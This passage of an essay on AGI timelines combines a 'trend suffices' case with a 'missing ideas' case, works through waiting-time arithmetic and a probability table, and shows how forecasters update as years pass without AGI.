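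Byrnes asked why Bouchard put the chance that seven years would be enough below 10%, when some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more. He suggested starting nearer to 50%, though he wasn't trying to prove that seven years would be enough. Bouchard answered that the low figure was an intuition from watching the field. Byrnes has the stronger argument. One case of very fast progress that stopped short of AGI cannot support 50% on its own, but it makes a figure below 10% hard to defend without a specific obstacle. Bouchard's arithmetic still applies to trend forecasters. If LLMs lead to AGI in 2027, they will have taken nine years from the papers of 2018.

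Development time can matter as much as the wait for the idea. If a missing idea takes nine years to find on average, and turning it into AGI takes another seven, researchers have only three years to find it if AGI is to arrive within ten. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%. The chance of AGI within ten years would be 59% if development took two years, and 67% if it took no time. But development may already have begun. Byrnes expects the decisive work to look like a collection of obscure papers until superintelligence is very close, and some of those papers may already exist.

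### Combining the two cases

A forecaster who is unsure whether an idea is missing does not have to choose between extending the trend and waiting for the idea. Let *w* be the probability that the trend suffices, meaning that present methods will reach AGI with the kinds of change that companies have been making every few years. The overall chance of AGI within ten years is then

P = w × P(AGI if the trend suffices) + (1 − w) × P(AGI if ideas are missing).

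Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 90% if the trend suffices and 10% if three ideas are missing. The 90% leaves room for wars, shortages of money or a deliberate halt. The 10% is the Erlang result for three ideas at nine years each, with no allowance for development. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. If there is an 80% chance that the trend suffices, it is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

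The table varies both the weight and the chance of success if something is missing.

| Probability that the trend suffices | Three ideas missing (10%) | Three ideas, research at double pace (38%) | One idea missing (67%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 48% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 64% | 79% |
| 80% | 74% | 80% | 85% |

The weight given to the trend matters most when several ideas are missing and people find them slowly. In the right-hand column, even someone who is fairly sure that present methods will fail should think AGI within ten years more likely than not. A sceptic therefore has to argue more than that something is missing. Benson-Tilsen does, since he thinks the ideas are rare and come in sequence. His forecast is mostly below the 10% in the top-left calculation, so he would need to assume more missing ideas or a longer wait for each, as well as give the trend little weight.

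No formula gives *w*, so forecasters have to judge it from evidence such as how models do on long, open-ended tasks, and that judgement can change quickly. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from its author's earlier estimate of about 15%, and Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates by more than a year in one quarter. Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If reports of faster research at Anthropic have already persuaded someone that the trend suffices, those reports give them less reason to move to the double-pace column as well.

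A forecaster should also lower the probability that the trend is enough as years pass without AGI. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, and ten years pass without AGI. That outcome had a 10% chance if the trend was enough and a 90% chance if three ideas were missing, so the probability that the trend was enough falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. A forecaster who started at 80% would fall to about 31%, and would then have to consider it more likely that the ideas were missing. Benson-Tilsen had asked why Demski's yearly chance of superhuman AI dropped so sharply after 2030 instead of spreading smoothly over later decades. Demski's answer was partly this kind of updating and partly that companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on computing for much longer.
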